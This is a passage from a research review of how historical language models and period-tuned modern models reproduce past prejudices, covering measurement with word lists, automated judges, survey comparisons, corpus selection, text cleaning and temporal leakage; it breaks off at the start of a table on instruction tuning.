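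With one published sample from each model, we can't tell whether the larger one is generally milder. The prompt also accounts for much of the hostility, because writers of the period often used that phrase to introduce complaints about Jews. Kocur concludes only that the models can be prompted to write such text. To test how closely a model matches its period, we would need to collect the real articles that contain the phrase and compare how often they are hostile with how often the model's continuations are.

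### Neutral prompts

To see what the models write without being prompted about a particular group, Kocur adapted a method that Sheng, Chang and others devised in 2019 for modern models. The prompts came from documents that Kocur kept out of training and that name no national, ethnic or religious group. A program then used a word list to search the continuations for such groups. The search found at least one group in 320 of the larger model's 2,577 continuations (12.42%) and in 12.77% of the smaller model's.

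Most mentions of a group are harmless, so someone had to read them. Kocur read 32 of the 320 in random order, with the list's charged terms unmarked, and judged three to be prejudiced. Kocur gives no overall rate, but the figures imply one. The last row of this table, and the range in the second row, are calculations from the published counts:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that name a group | 12.42% | 11.1–13.7% |
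| Share of those that are prejudiced (3 of 32) | 9.4% | about 3–24% |
| Prejudiced continuations overall | about 1.2% | roughly 0.4–3% |

At a rate of 1.2%, a reader of 100 continuations would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one prejudiced passage. The chance would be about 33% at the low end of the range and about 95% at the high end.

The overall rate probably understates prejudice as a whole, because the word list covers only national, ethnic and religious groups. A passage about the feebleness of women would count only if it also mentioned a listed group, such as Germans. The prompts may lower the rate further, because documents that name no nation or religion are unlikely to be typical of the newspapers and magazines that make up most of the corpus. The rate is also measured per continuation, so longer continuations would probably give a higher one.

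### Do the newspapers have the same rate?

Kocur doesn't report screening the held-out newspapers for prejudice, so it can't show whether prejudiced text is as common in the model's output as in its corpus. It does make that comparison for spelling. Some Polish words had two spellings before 1918, and the larger model used the newer one 27.3% of the time, against 32.8% in the same amount of held-out text. The 95% ranges overlap almost entirely.

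A fair comparison needs prompts drawn at random from all the held-out documents. Kocur's prompts come from documents that name no group, so their real continuations would score zero as a benchmark, and all of the model's prejudice would seem to originate with the model.

This comparison would take little work. A reader would check every flagged passage in 2,577 continuations by the model and 2,577 real ones from newspapers, perhaps 640 passages in all. If the model's true rate of prejudiced text is 1.2%, the test would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a newspaper rate twice as high, and about a 40% chance of detecting one 1.5 times as high.

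We also can't guess which way a difference would go. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared text written by modern models with a baseline from Wikipedia. The models tended to exaggerate the baseline's patterns of positive and negative sentiment, but they often softened its most negative ones. Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the models' full training text, so the study doesn't directly measure how faithfully they reproduce that text. Still, it suggests that one model could exaggerate some of its corpus's prejudices and weaken others.

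### Five automated judges

Because reading by hand is slow, researchers often have a modern language model score the text instead. Kocur gave five such models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral-Large, the same written definition of prejudice and the same 301 continuations, which an earlier version of the word list had flagged. The most lenient model labeled 6.3% of the continuations prejudiced (about 19), and the strictest labeled 39.9% (about 120).

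The wording of the definition doesn't seem to be the cause. Kocur changed it between two runs to stop the judges from labeling a passage "unclear" just because it was cut off. The four judges given the new wording used "unclear" 27 times instead of 101, but the rate of prejudice each one found changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

Kocur also measured the judges' agreement with the hand reading using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The values ranged from 0.07 to 0.47. The comparison used 27 passages, of which Kocur had called three prejudiced, so changing one verdict moves kappa by more than 0.1. This is too little evidence to pick the best judge. It is also unclear how closely a second human reader would have agreed with Kocur.

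A prejudice rate from a single automated judge is therefore close to meaningless on its own, and rates from different judges can't be compared. Using one judge for both the model and the corpus is better, but false alarms still shrink the difference between them. Suppose a judge flags 80% of prejudiced passages and 10% of the others. If 10% of the corpus passages and 20% of the model's are prejudiced, the judge reports 17% and 24%, so a doubling looks like a rise of about two fifths. Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

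true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of prejudiced passages that the judge flags and f is the share of other passages that it flags. For the model, this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is correct. But estimating s to within ten percentage points takes about 60 passages known to be prejudiced. At Kocur's rate of three in 32, a reader would have to read about 640 flagged passages to find them, as many as in the comparison by hand. Automated judges save work only in much larger tests, and only if their error rates are the same for real and generated text. Those rates could easily differ, since passages from small models are incoherent more often than passages from real newspapers.

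### Words that were once neutral

Old vocabulary is one likely source of the judges' errors. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) list 19 English words with both an inoffensive and a derogatory sense, including "retarded", "inbred", "mongrel" and "wench". They argue that modern models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been insults, because the models learned mostly from recent web text and were then trained to follow modern moderation policies. They cite earlier research for this and don't measure it themselves. If they are right, a modern judge might flag a Victorian doctor's note about a child's "retarded" growth.

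Such errors would partly cancel out when a judge scores both a historical model and its corpus. But a modern model rarely uses these words in their old senses, so comparing the two models would make the historical one look more prejudiced than it is.

Asking the judge to think like someone from the period worked poorly in HALTT. Franzese and colleagues had two of Google's Gemini 3 models pick out the offensive words from a list of 522, once in the role of an early-twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one. Words picked in only one role became candidates for the lexicon. The candidates from any two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20% on average, and the overlap between the two models was about 5%.

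Franzese and colleagues dealt with this by pooling ten runs for each model, keeping the 23 words that both models found, and removing four by hand. That may be enough to build a word list, but nobody could score thousands of passages that way. The instructions for the early linguist also gave "retarded" and "snowflake" as examples of inoffensive words, so finding those two on the final list is not independent evidence that the method works.

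In another step, they hid the word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions, to avoid modern associations. Researchers could try something similar with period text by replacing a doubtful word with a historian's explanation of what it meant in that sentence.

All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues think this is because the historical half of their material comes from American newspapers, which seldom printed open insults. The list therefore doesn't help with the opposite error, where a judge misses an insult that has lost its force. For example, a modern judge might read "Jewish tavern-keeper" as only an occupation.

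### Twelve questions for talkie

The most systematic test of a historical model's social attitudes seems to be one that Yakura and colleagues ran on talkie while preparing their experiment. They chose 12 questions from American opinion surveys, on subjects such as married women's paid work, women in high political office, marriage between people of different races, and same-sex relations. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary, so that the judgement had to come from the model. For example, talkie had to complete a sentence with a judgement of a married woman taking a paying job "when her husband can already support the ...", followed by a reason.

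Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each question and recorded the majority position. For eight of the questions, they compared that position with the oldest available Gallup poll. Talkie's majority position matched the poll on five of the eight. It matched on five of seven if abortion is excluded, because Gallup asked about a specific case and the researchers asked Talkie about abortion in general.

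This is weak evidence that talkie reflects the opinions of its time. A model that picked sides by tossing a coin would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, after talkie's cutoff, and Yakura and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice rather than a test against opinion in 1930. Luo and colleagues point out that talkie correctly names the US president of 1936, so some text from after the cutoff may also have helped it match the polls.

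Comparing only majorities also hides how strong a prejudice is. If 55% of the public and 95% of the model's answers condemned a practice, the two would count as agreeing. Publishing how the 25 answers split next to the poll percentages would show the difference, although with only 25 answers the margin of error would still be up to 20 percentage points.

The answers show that talkie expresses some prejudices without a hostile prompt. It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful" and blamed the difference of race. Yakura and colleagues picked that answer by hand from those on the majority side, so it is more representative than the single replies that talkie's critics have shown. But the prompt named the subject, so the test doesn't measure how often talkie would bring it up.

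Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the 12 questions, partly because the researchers chose questions on which opinion had shifted or was contested. GPT-5.5 also took neither side in 94 of its 300 initial answers, so the researchers made it choose one.

General questions may also draw less prejudiced answers than specific ones. When people chatted freely with talkie in the experiment that followed, they often challenged it for endorsing equality in the abstract and then judging particular groups differently. A test limited to whether all people are equal could make the model look much less prejudiced than one about marriage or work.

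### Models and groups still to test

No test of this kind seems to have been published for Ranke-4B or GPT-1900. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-1900, but not its views of women, race or empire. The same gap exists outside English and Polish. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents a model trained on classical Chinese texts selected as pre-1840. Liu tested how well the cutoff holds and how well the model understands classical Chinese, but didn't test for prejudice.

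Anyone running such a test on a model that covers a long period will need to match the dates of the model's text and the real text. Underwood and colleagues found that when talkie imitated a given nineteenth-century decade, it tended to sound more modern than real passages from that century, probably because more of its training text comes from later years. If its attitudes are also too modern, its writing could differ in prejudice from an 1840s newspaper simply because it resembles one from the 1920s.

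A screen for prejudice against women would also need to cover more than insults. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), a study of 6,531 speeches related to women's suffrage, distinguishes hostile sexism, which presents women as inferior, from benevolent sexism, which flatters them as delicate and in need of protection. A word list, and perhaps an automated judge, could miss a speech that praised women as too pure for politics. Historians could label a sample of suffrage speeches for both kinds of sexism, then apply the same labels to a model's continuations of the speeches' opening lines. TimeCapsule would be a good model to test on speeches made before 1875, because much of its training text comes from parliamentary and legal papers.

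## Can a modern model be tuned or prompted to hold a past period's prejudices?

Training a model from scratch on old text takes a lot of computing, and the result usually writes less fluently than a modern chatbot. Asking a modern model to play a Victorian costs almost nothing, and training it further on old books costs little more. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens tuned a commercial model for $29.50, a fiftieth of the estimated cost of training GPT-1914.

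The drawback is that modern text has already shaped the model, and its makers have usually trained it to avoid giving offence. In a Victorian role, it might be more or less prejudiced than people were at the time. It might also show about the same amount of prejudice without having learned any of it from Victorian text.

### Continuing the prose of 1914

When Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens prompted GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914, their model for estimating a text's date placed most of the results around the twenty-first century. The researchers compared these estimates with those for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006, while GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one example of period prose and 0.350 after twenty, so extra examples didn't help.

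Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002. But a model that only estimates dates probably relies on coarse features of style, and it could miss a modern opinion in an old-fashioned sentence.

The researchers therefore turned to human readers. They picked 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace when it belonged to Germany. Some passages described places outside Europe and included racial generalisations. The researchers wrote a question for each passage to answer, then tuned five copies of GPT-4o-mini, each on four fifths of the pairs, and tested each copy on the remaining fifth.

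Three experts first judged answers one at a time. They found 48% of the answers from the untuned GPT-4o-mini plausible for 1914, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the tuned copies. They found the task hard, partly because they had to ask "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" In a second test, new experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the real passage. They chose it 56% of the time, the tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

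Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require training on period prose from the start. Tuning fell short in the human tests, but the tests didn't include GPT-1914, so they don't show whether training from scratch would do better. Its prose was less coherent than GPT-4o's, so readers might have spotted it too.

These experiments also tested style and plausibility, not prejudice. A tuned model could reproduce the period's long sentences without its contempt for foreigners. Historians could use the 250 questions for a blind reading like the one suggested for TimeCapsule, counting the racial generalisations in the real and generated answers.

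### Answering from a stated position

Underwood, Nelson, Wilkens and four others later built Chronologic, the benchmark on which commercial models wrote better period answers than talkie did. Each question comes with a description of the supposed writer, sometimes only a date and nationality but sometimes also a profession or politics.

One question is about how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. In the real answer, Basu credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay wrote about education. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. Both are authentic views from British India, so a model can't choose between them using only a general sense of how "people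 in the past" thought.

For questions like this, an AI judge compares the model's answer with real answers from the period and with wrong ones. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that real period answers average 90. A separate score for date fidelity reaches 100 when a model's answers are as easy to date to the right period as authentic text.

| Model | Longer answers from a stated position | Date fidelity |
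|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 12.6 | 54.4 |
| talkie, chat version | 32.9 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, tuned on period text | 53.8 | 98.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 |

The earlier finding that prompting fails no longer holds for style. GPT-6-Astra, with no tuning on period text, matches the style of the right decade far more reliably than GPT-4o did. Tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples raised its score for longer answers by about ten points but lowered its score for filling gaps in passages from 65.6 to 38.9. Talkie's lead over GPT-4o in longer answers is smaller than the roughly 11 points needed for statistical significance.

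To check whether the descriptions mattered, Underwood and colleagues shuffled them, so that GPT-5.4 answered each question from somebody else's position. Its score for longer answers fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The model was clearly using the descriptions, but it still scored higher with the wrong ones than GPT-4.1 did with the right ones. Much of a high score must therefore come from general skill at period writing and clues in the question, and less from taking the stated point of view.

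Chronologic doesn't measure prejudice, but when Underwood and colleagues read the answers, they noticed that recent models tend to exaggerate whatever differs from modern social norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women may become far too pious. If the same tendency affects opinions, a model would portray a colonial official as more contemptuous than most real officials were. Safety training might cause the opposite error, and without a measurement we can't say which error is larger.

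A model can also score well without reproducing how common an opinion was. If 60% of officials' reports on some Indian district called its people lazy, a model that wrote this every time could still score well, because each answer is plausible for an official. To reproduce the 60%, the model must assign realistic probabilities to different answers. Talkie's base version came first on the part of the benchmark that tests this, but Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model yet did well enough on it to support research of this kind.

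### One model for each decade of novels

The most direct attempt to give modern models a past period's prejudices comes from Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They collected 593 novels from 1950 to 2019, nearly all from American bestseller lists, with 64 to 97 per decade. They then tuned a separate copy of each of three modern models (Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral) on each decade's novels, which gave 21 tuned models.

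In the test for bias, each model finished sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Each model answered 21 prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, 50 times each. GPT-4 then sorted the answers by the kind of person they described, but left many unsorted because an answer might give only a name.

Llama 3 provides the figures that Madhusudan and colleagues highlight. Its share of women among CEOs rose from 8% with the novels of the 1950s to 22% with those of the 2010s, and the paper's summary presents this as a rise in women in leadership roles. The paper's appendix gives the results for the other two models:

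| Answer (1950s novels → 2010s novels) | Llama 3 | Gemini | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is a woman | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% → 12% | 2% → 10% | 16% → 22% |
| A brilliant mathematician is Black | 28% → 6% | 20% → 34% | 14% → 10% |
| The person accused of defacing a monument is a Muslim | 22% → 48% | 22% → 32% | 38% → 42% |

Not all the trends in the table are consistent across the three models, although Madhusudan and colleagues write that they are. Gemini's figure for women as CEOs was nearly the same in the first and last decades, and higher in every decade in between. Gemini's and Llama's figures for Black mathematicians moved in opposite directions. The figures for same-sex engagements and Muslims rose in all three models, although Mixtral's figure for Muslims rose by only two answers out of 50.

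With 50 answers per prompt, Llama's rise from 8% to 22% is a rise from four answers to eleven. Two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time. The figures for all seven decades are stronger evidence, since a trend as steep as Llama's would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But this is one of many trends the researchers could have picked, and they tuned only one copy of Llama per decade. A second copy, trained on the same novels in a different order, might answer differently.

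### Did the prejudice come from the novels?

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the bias comes mainly from the books and not from the modern models. They support this in three ways:

- Tuning put the novels' content into the models. Of the names of people, places and organisations in Llama's answers to a set of test prompts, 0.4% appeared in the 1950s novels before tuning and 23.4% afterwards.
- The tuned models gave different answers from the untuned ones.
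- The three models ended up with similar biases. Averaged over the decades, they made the nurse a woman in 69–73% of answers and the CEO a man in 47–53%.

The first point shows that the models learned names, which is much easier than learning attitudes. The second shows that tuning had some effect, but it made Llama mention Islam less often and Gemini mention it more. The third would be good evidence if the models had disagreed about nurses and CEOs before tuning, but all three learned from large amounts of modern text, so they may have agreed from the start.

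Comparing the 1950s and 2010s copies of Llama provides a stronger argument. Both copies began as the same model and went through the same procedure, so a reliable difference between them must come from the novels. The comparison largely cancels out what the modern model contributed to both.

Even then, the novels might have worked only as a clue to the date. A modern model has learned a good deal about the 1950s, including that few women ran companies. A few dozen novels full of typewriters and telegrams could lead it to write as if it were 1955, drawing on what modern authors have written about that decade. The bias would then change from decade to decade in the expected direction, even if it didn't match the bias in the novels.

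Some of the answers look much closer to the modern model than to the novels. When a male colleague introduced "his partner" at an office party, Llama tuned on 1950s bestsellers made the partner a man 64% of the time. It also made the brilliant mathematician in another prompt Black more often than white. Neither pattern is likely in popular novels of the 1950s. Modern usage could explain the first result, because "partner" now often suggests a same-sex couple. The wording of both prompts may have influenced the answers more than the novels did.

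Comparing the models with the books would settle much of this, but Madhusudan and colleagues made only a brief comparison. They trained static vectors on the 1950s novels and used relative distance to score five roles for gender. They got no score for "CEO" because the term doesn't occur in those novels. They present this as an advantage of tuned models, which can answer questions about roles that the books rarely mention. But it is a serious problem for a test of fidelity, because the novels provide no score to compare with the 8%. "President of the company" would have been a better choice for the period.

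For the roles that did get a score, the vectors and the model don't clearly agree. "Nurse" and "homemaker" lie nearer to the words for women, as expected. "Murderer" does too, according to the paper's key, with a score of −0.33 against −0.44 for "nurse". Yet Llama tuned on the same novels made the murderer a man in 88% of its answers. All the words may lean towards women for some technical reason, or the novels may often put murderers in the same passages as female victims. Madhusudan and colleagues don't discuss the mismatch.

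A proper check would apply the same measure to the novels, the original model and the tuned model. The result could then be a single fraction:

share of the gap closed = (tuned − original) / (novels − original)

Suppose that women are 30% of company heads in the original model's stories, 4% in the novels and 17% in the tuned model's stories. Tuning has closed (17 − 30) / (4 − 30) = 50% of the gap, but the tuned model's percentage is still more than four times that of the novels. This fraction becomes unreliable when the original model's percentage is close to the novels', so all three percentages should also be reported.

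Researchers could test whether the 1950s novels serve only as a clue to the date by removing every passage about women at work and tuning the model again. If it still writes almost all company heads as men, it didn't need those passages to learn the pattern. They could also tune a copy on 1950s texts that hardly mention people, such as repair manuals. If that copy shifts as far as the one tuned on novels, the stereotype probably comes from what the modern model had already learned about the 1950s.

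### Continued pretraining on films and magazines

Besides tuning a modern model on questions or unfinished sentences, researchers can continue its pretraining, which keeps the model's original task. They have tried this mostly on BERT, whose word vectors are easy to test.

In an early example, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer from Film Data* (Bertsch, Oh and colleagues, 2022) further trained a separate copy of BERT for each decade from the 1910s to the 2010s, using film subtitles from that decade. It then used six association tests on sentence vectors to measure whether words or names for men lay closer to careers, mathematics and science than those for women did. The original BERT had no significant association in any test. The copies for the 1910s and 1920s had five each, and later copies had fewer and mostly weaker ones.

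Having results for the original model is an advantage over the study of novels. But those results come from May and colleagues' tests, which can't show that a model is unbiased, so BERT may have had stereotypes that they missed. Some of the changes are also too abrupt to reflect public attitudes. In the test that associates mathematics with words such as "he" and "she", the effect size was 0.63 for the 1920s, towards men, and −1.10 for the 1930s, towards women. Bertsch and colleagues suggest the arrival of sound and the Hays Code, Hollywood's system of self-censorship, as possible causes of the break around 1930. In either case, the model would reflect changes in how studios made films. The researchers didn't measure the stereotypes in the subtitles themselves, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the films and how much from unstable training.

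A model's bias scores can be checked against surveys and census figures from the period. In *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, Ge, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave BERT and three other models further training on 30.6 million words of American text from the 1990s. They used relative distance to score adjectives and occupations for gender, then compared the scores with a 1990 survey of gender stereotypes and 1990 census figures. As a benchmark, they trained static word2vec vectors from scratch on the same text. Scores from these vectors had an r² of 0.099 with the survey and 0.284 with the census.

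Before the extra training, no layer of any of the four models matched the survey as well as word2vec did. The training improved BERT the most and GPT-2 the least. After it, only BERT's first five layers beat word2vec on both adjectives and occupations. Ge and colleagues recommend averaging BERT's layers up to the sixth for research on historical bias.

That advice assumes that a closer match to the survey means a better picture of the period. This is reasonable for the 1990s, but BERT's closer match doesn't show that it had captured the 1990s text more faithfully. The word2vec vectors were trained only on that text, while BERT had already been trained on far more text, most of it recent. Its advantage could come from modern gender stereotypes learned in that earlier training, which would still be fairly close to those of 1990. For 1890, the same stereotypes could make BERT's picture of the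 period less accurate, and there is no survey from that time to check it against.

### Does the model follow the decade or the century?

Yingqiu Ge, Jinghang Gu and two colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University extended this work to a hundred years of text in *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026), presented at the 38th North American Conference on Chinese Linguistics. They trained BERT further on English text from decades between the 1910s and the 2010s, and compared the resulting models with survey answers about gender and with the shares of men and women in various occupations.

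One study tested whether the amount of training text or its date better explains how closely a model matches people's attitudes. Some of its models were trained on a growing collection that started with text from the 1950s and added one decade at a time. These models didn't match the 1950s survey any better as the collection grew, and they performed much like models trained on single decades. The model that best matched a survey wasn't always trained on text from the same decade. Changes in the models tended to lag behind major historical events.

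For occupations, the researchers plotted how well the models from successive decades matched each of three sets of figures, from the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. The three curves had almost the same shape but different heights. The researchers conclude that continued pretraining brings BERT closer to long-lasting ideas about gender, rather than just to the attitudes of the moment.

If this is right, a historian could test whether a tuned model links nursing with women, but could not use it to tell whether that link weakened between 1910 and 1920. The finding is plausible because books and newspapers repeat old ideas, and it fits the steady relation Garg and colleagues found between word vectors and census figures.

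The similarity between the models may also have simpler explanations. Every model in the study started from the same BERT, so part of what they share may come from its modern training text rather than from a century of print. The occupation figures also change slowly. Nurses were mostly women and carpenters mostly men in the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. If the three sets of figures rank occupations in nearly the same order, any model will match all three about equally well, and the curves will have similar shapes whatever the model has learned. The published abstract gives no correlations or corpus sizes, so the strength of the result is hard to judge.

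Two more tests would help distinguish these explanations. One is to repeat the analysis with static vectors trained from scratch on each decade's text, which removes the influence of BERT's modern training. The other is to use only the occupations whose share of women changed most between the 1950s and the 1990s. The model's gender associations for those occupations should shift with the share of women if they reflect each decade, but should stay with the sex that used to do the work if they reflect only long-lasting ideas.

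## Which choices in building a historical model change its prejudices?

The builders of a historical model choose its sources, clean the text, try to keep later documents out and decide how to tune the finished model. Any of these choices could make the model more or less prejudiced, but published work hardly ever measures the effect. The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed the pronouns in modern models' training text.

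| Choice | What researchers have measured | Effect on prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Spelling and party politics in different newspapers | Argued only |
| Cleaning | How efficiently a model learns | Apparently not measured |
| Keeping out later text | Knowledge of later events | Apparently not measured |
| Tuning | Recall of events, ability to follow instructions | Argued only |
| Model size | How often a model names ethnic, national or religious groups | No clear difference in mentions |
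| Pronouns in the training text (modern models) | Gender stereotypes | Measured: stereotypes weakened |

### Choosing the sources

The small part of TypewriterLM's corpus that doesn't come from Harvard includes other British Library books (1.7%), Hansard (0.36%) and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court (0.07%). The Harvard collection leans towards American publications. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how this mix affects the model, which makes it hard to compare TypewriterLM with other historical models. If TypewriterLM wrote less about empire than TimeCapsule does, the reason could be its later cutoff, its American books or its much smaller share of parliamentary papers.

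Spelling in the Polish corpus shows how strongly the choice of sources can affect a measurement. Kocur counted two spellings, and the newer one makes up 52% of the relevant words in print from the Russian Empire, 24% in print from Austria-Hungary and 7% in print from the German Empire. The corpus average is 28% because most of the text is Austro-Hungarian. With equal numbers of these words from the Russian and Austro-Hungarian empires, the average would be about 38%.

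Newspapers from one city can differ even more. In Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used the newer spelling 5% of the time and *Dziennik Polski* 98%. Kocur also charts the spelling by decade for Warsaw, Kraków and Lwów, but a single newspaper typically supplies almost half of the words for each point. A change between decades may therefore mean only that libraries scanned different newspapers. An apparent change in hostility to Jews could have the same cause, since hostility probably also varied between editors. Kocur's catalogue records would let researchers measure hostility in each newspaper separately.

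*Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) examined which British newspapers have been digitised. The British Newspaper Archive holds over 92 million pages, or about 150 billion words, but that is less than a fifth of the newspapers in the British Library. To find out what was missing, the researchers used Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a Victorian guide for advertisers that listed each paper's price and declared politics. Early digitisation projects favoured openly Conservative and Liberal papers over neutral and independent ones, and later projects shifted the balance. Two models with the same cutoff date could therefore learn from different political mixes of newspapers because their builders downloaded the archive in different years.

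Researchers can use a directory like this to reweight the text. Suppose party papers are 80% of a digitised collection but were only 50% of the newspapers in print, and 10% of passages about the Irish are hostile in party papers and 4% in neutral ones. If both kinds of paper mention the Irish equally often, the collection's rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4% = 8.8%, while the true rate for print is 7%. Counting each neutral passage 2.5 times and each party passage 0.625 times corrects the figure.

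Reweighting works less well for training a model than for counting, because the neutral papers would have to appear several times in the training data and the model might memorise them. Reweighting also can't restore papers that nobody scanned or that the directory left out. Beelen and colleagues note that Mitchell's directory didn't list several suffragette publications that are now in the archive, so a corpus matched to the directory would leave out some of the period's strongest arguments for women's rights.

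Göttlich and colleagues report the view of a researcher named Ahmad that historical models could reproduce colonial hierarchies, because archives survive and are digitised unequally and a few languages dominate. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* calls talkie a "mid-Atlantic ghost of 19th century print culture". Both descriptions are plausible, but neither comes with a comparison of models trained on different sources.

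### Cleaning the text

Kocur's main filter removed any line of four or more words in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. This got rid of a lot of scanning debris, but it also thinned out tables, price lists and dated entries. The deleted lines were about a tenth of the total but contained 52% of all the digits.

In a colonial archive, the same rule could remove evidence of slavery. An estate inventory might have a line such as "Cuffee, carpenter, 34, £80", giving an enslaved man's name, trade, age and price. Only two of its four items are words, so the filter would delete it. Such lines are strong evidence that owners treated people as property, and without them enslaved people would be less closely associated with trade and prices in the corpus. The model's bias could then match the cleaned corpus's bias perfectly and still understate the archive's.

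Small changes to a threshold can also matter. Another of Kocur's filters identifies Polish text by requiring that very common words make up at least 3% of it. A 5% threshold would have rejected 373 files, including Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, with its entries on Jews, women and foreign peoples. Kocur considers the encyclopedia the densest available source of what a nineteenth-century Pole knew. A separate filter for Cyrillic letters rejects bilingual gazettes from the period of Russian rule, which removes some of the official view of the Poles.

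Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with high scan-quality scores and dropped paragraphs shorter than 100 characters, or about 17 words. The first rule may remove more cheap pamphlets than well-printed books. The second removes short lines of dialogue, which could reduce the share of text in which novelists imitated the speech of servants or foreigners.

Levine and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on how cleaning the training text affects a model's ability, but they did not measure prejudice. For the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same documents. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Testing those models for stereotypes would take little extra work. Cleaner text might well give a model stronger stereotypes, because it would learn all the associations in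 the text more efficiently.

### Later text that gets in

Temporal leakage can come from the documents themselves or from their catalogue entries. Libraries add ownership stamps, donors' names and catalogue numbers to old books, and publishers add modern introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues used rules to remove much of this added text. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems sometimes inserted modern facts when transcribing page scans.

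Wrong catalogue dates can let whole documents from after the cutoff into the training text. TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, generated the claim that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that the catalogue had dated to 1882, the year the series began. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was a passage crediting the civil rights movement with winning the act, in the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Unlike a library stamp, this kind of text could change what a model writes about race.

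A similar leak explains how talkie can name the US president of 1936. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency, and that the current one has also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They had already used a program to filter the corpus for anachronistic phrases.

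Luo and colleagues test for leakage with a list of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. One test measures how surprised a model is by each event. The researchers give it a short description with the year and calculate

bits per byte = −ln(probability of the text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

At its average rates, TypewriterLM needs about 74 bits to encode a 60-byte description of an event before its cutoff and 96 bits for one after it. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the later description is over four million times less probable. Llama 3.1, a modern model, shows no such rise over the same years, so the later descriptions aren't inherently harder to predict. But a few events could easily have leaked into the training data without being noticeable in an average over hundreds.

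The other test is the recall test that TimeCapsule failed. Luo and colleagues dropped 196 events whose descriptions contained a year. They kept only the 1,744 events that one of Google's Gemini models could answer correctly, and used the same model to mark the historical models' answers. Talkie's chat version gave a correct detail about 0.9% of events after its cutoff (about nine of 1,025). The more heavily tuned version of TypewriterLM did so for 0.6% (about seven of 1,168).

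As with TimeCapsule, a low rate is only weak evidence that little later text leaked in, because TypewriterLM also recalls few events from before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that both tests could also miss later social values. The tests use datable events, but a 1960s introduction might condemn a Victorian novelist's treatment of Jews without mentioning any event after 1880.

Tests based on words would detect some of this. Kocur tested whether the Polish models did badly on post-1918 words only because the filters had used the same words to find and exclude later documents. A second list of 14 words that the filters never used, including "penicillin", "radar" and "supermarket", gave almost the same result (3.997 bits per byte against 3.947). Researchers could build a similar list of words associated with later attitudes, such as "sexism" and "decolonisation", but it would still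 miss modern opinions expressed in old words, such as "women are the equals of men".

The total amount of leaked text is a poor guide to its effect. Kocur excluded 3,733 documents and estimates that known later text makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of what remains. It includes 11 volumes of Proust in Polish translations from the late 1930s, and the later parts of his novel discuss homosexuality at length. If the leaked text is 0.04% of the corpus and one leaked passage in ten discusses the subject, while one in 10,000 does so elsewhere, the leaked share of everything the model reads about it is

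(0.0004 × 0.1) / (0.0004 × 0.1 + 0.9996 × 0.0001) = 29%

Leakage is therefore most likely to distort a model's attitudes on subjects that the period's print avoided.

### Tuning the model to answer questions

Even if the base model is free of later text, its builders may introduce modern views when they turn it into a chatbot. They need thousands of example questions with good answers, which are easiest to get from a modern model. The builders of TypewriterLM, talkie and Ranke-4B have tried to limit this in different ways.

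| Model | Source of the answers | Role of modern models |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, small set | 1,000 answers from passages dated before 1913, plus 30 dialogues | Ranked the answers; Claude Opus wrote the questions |
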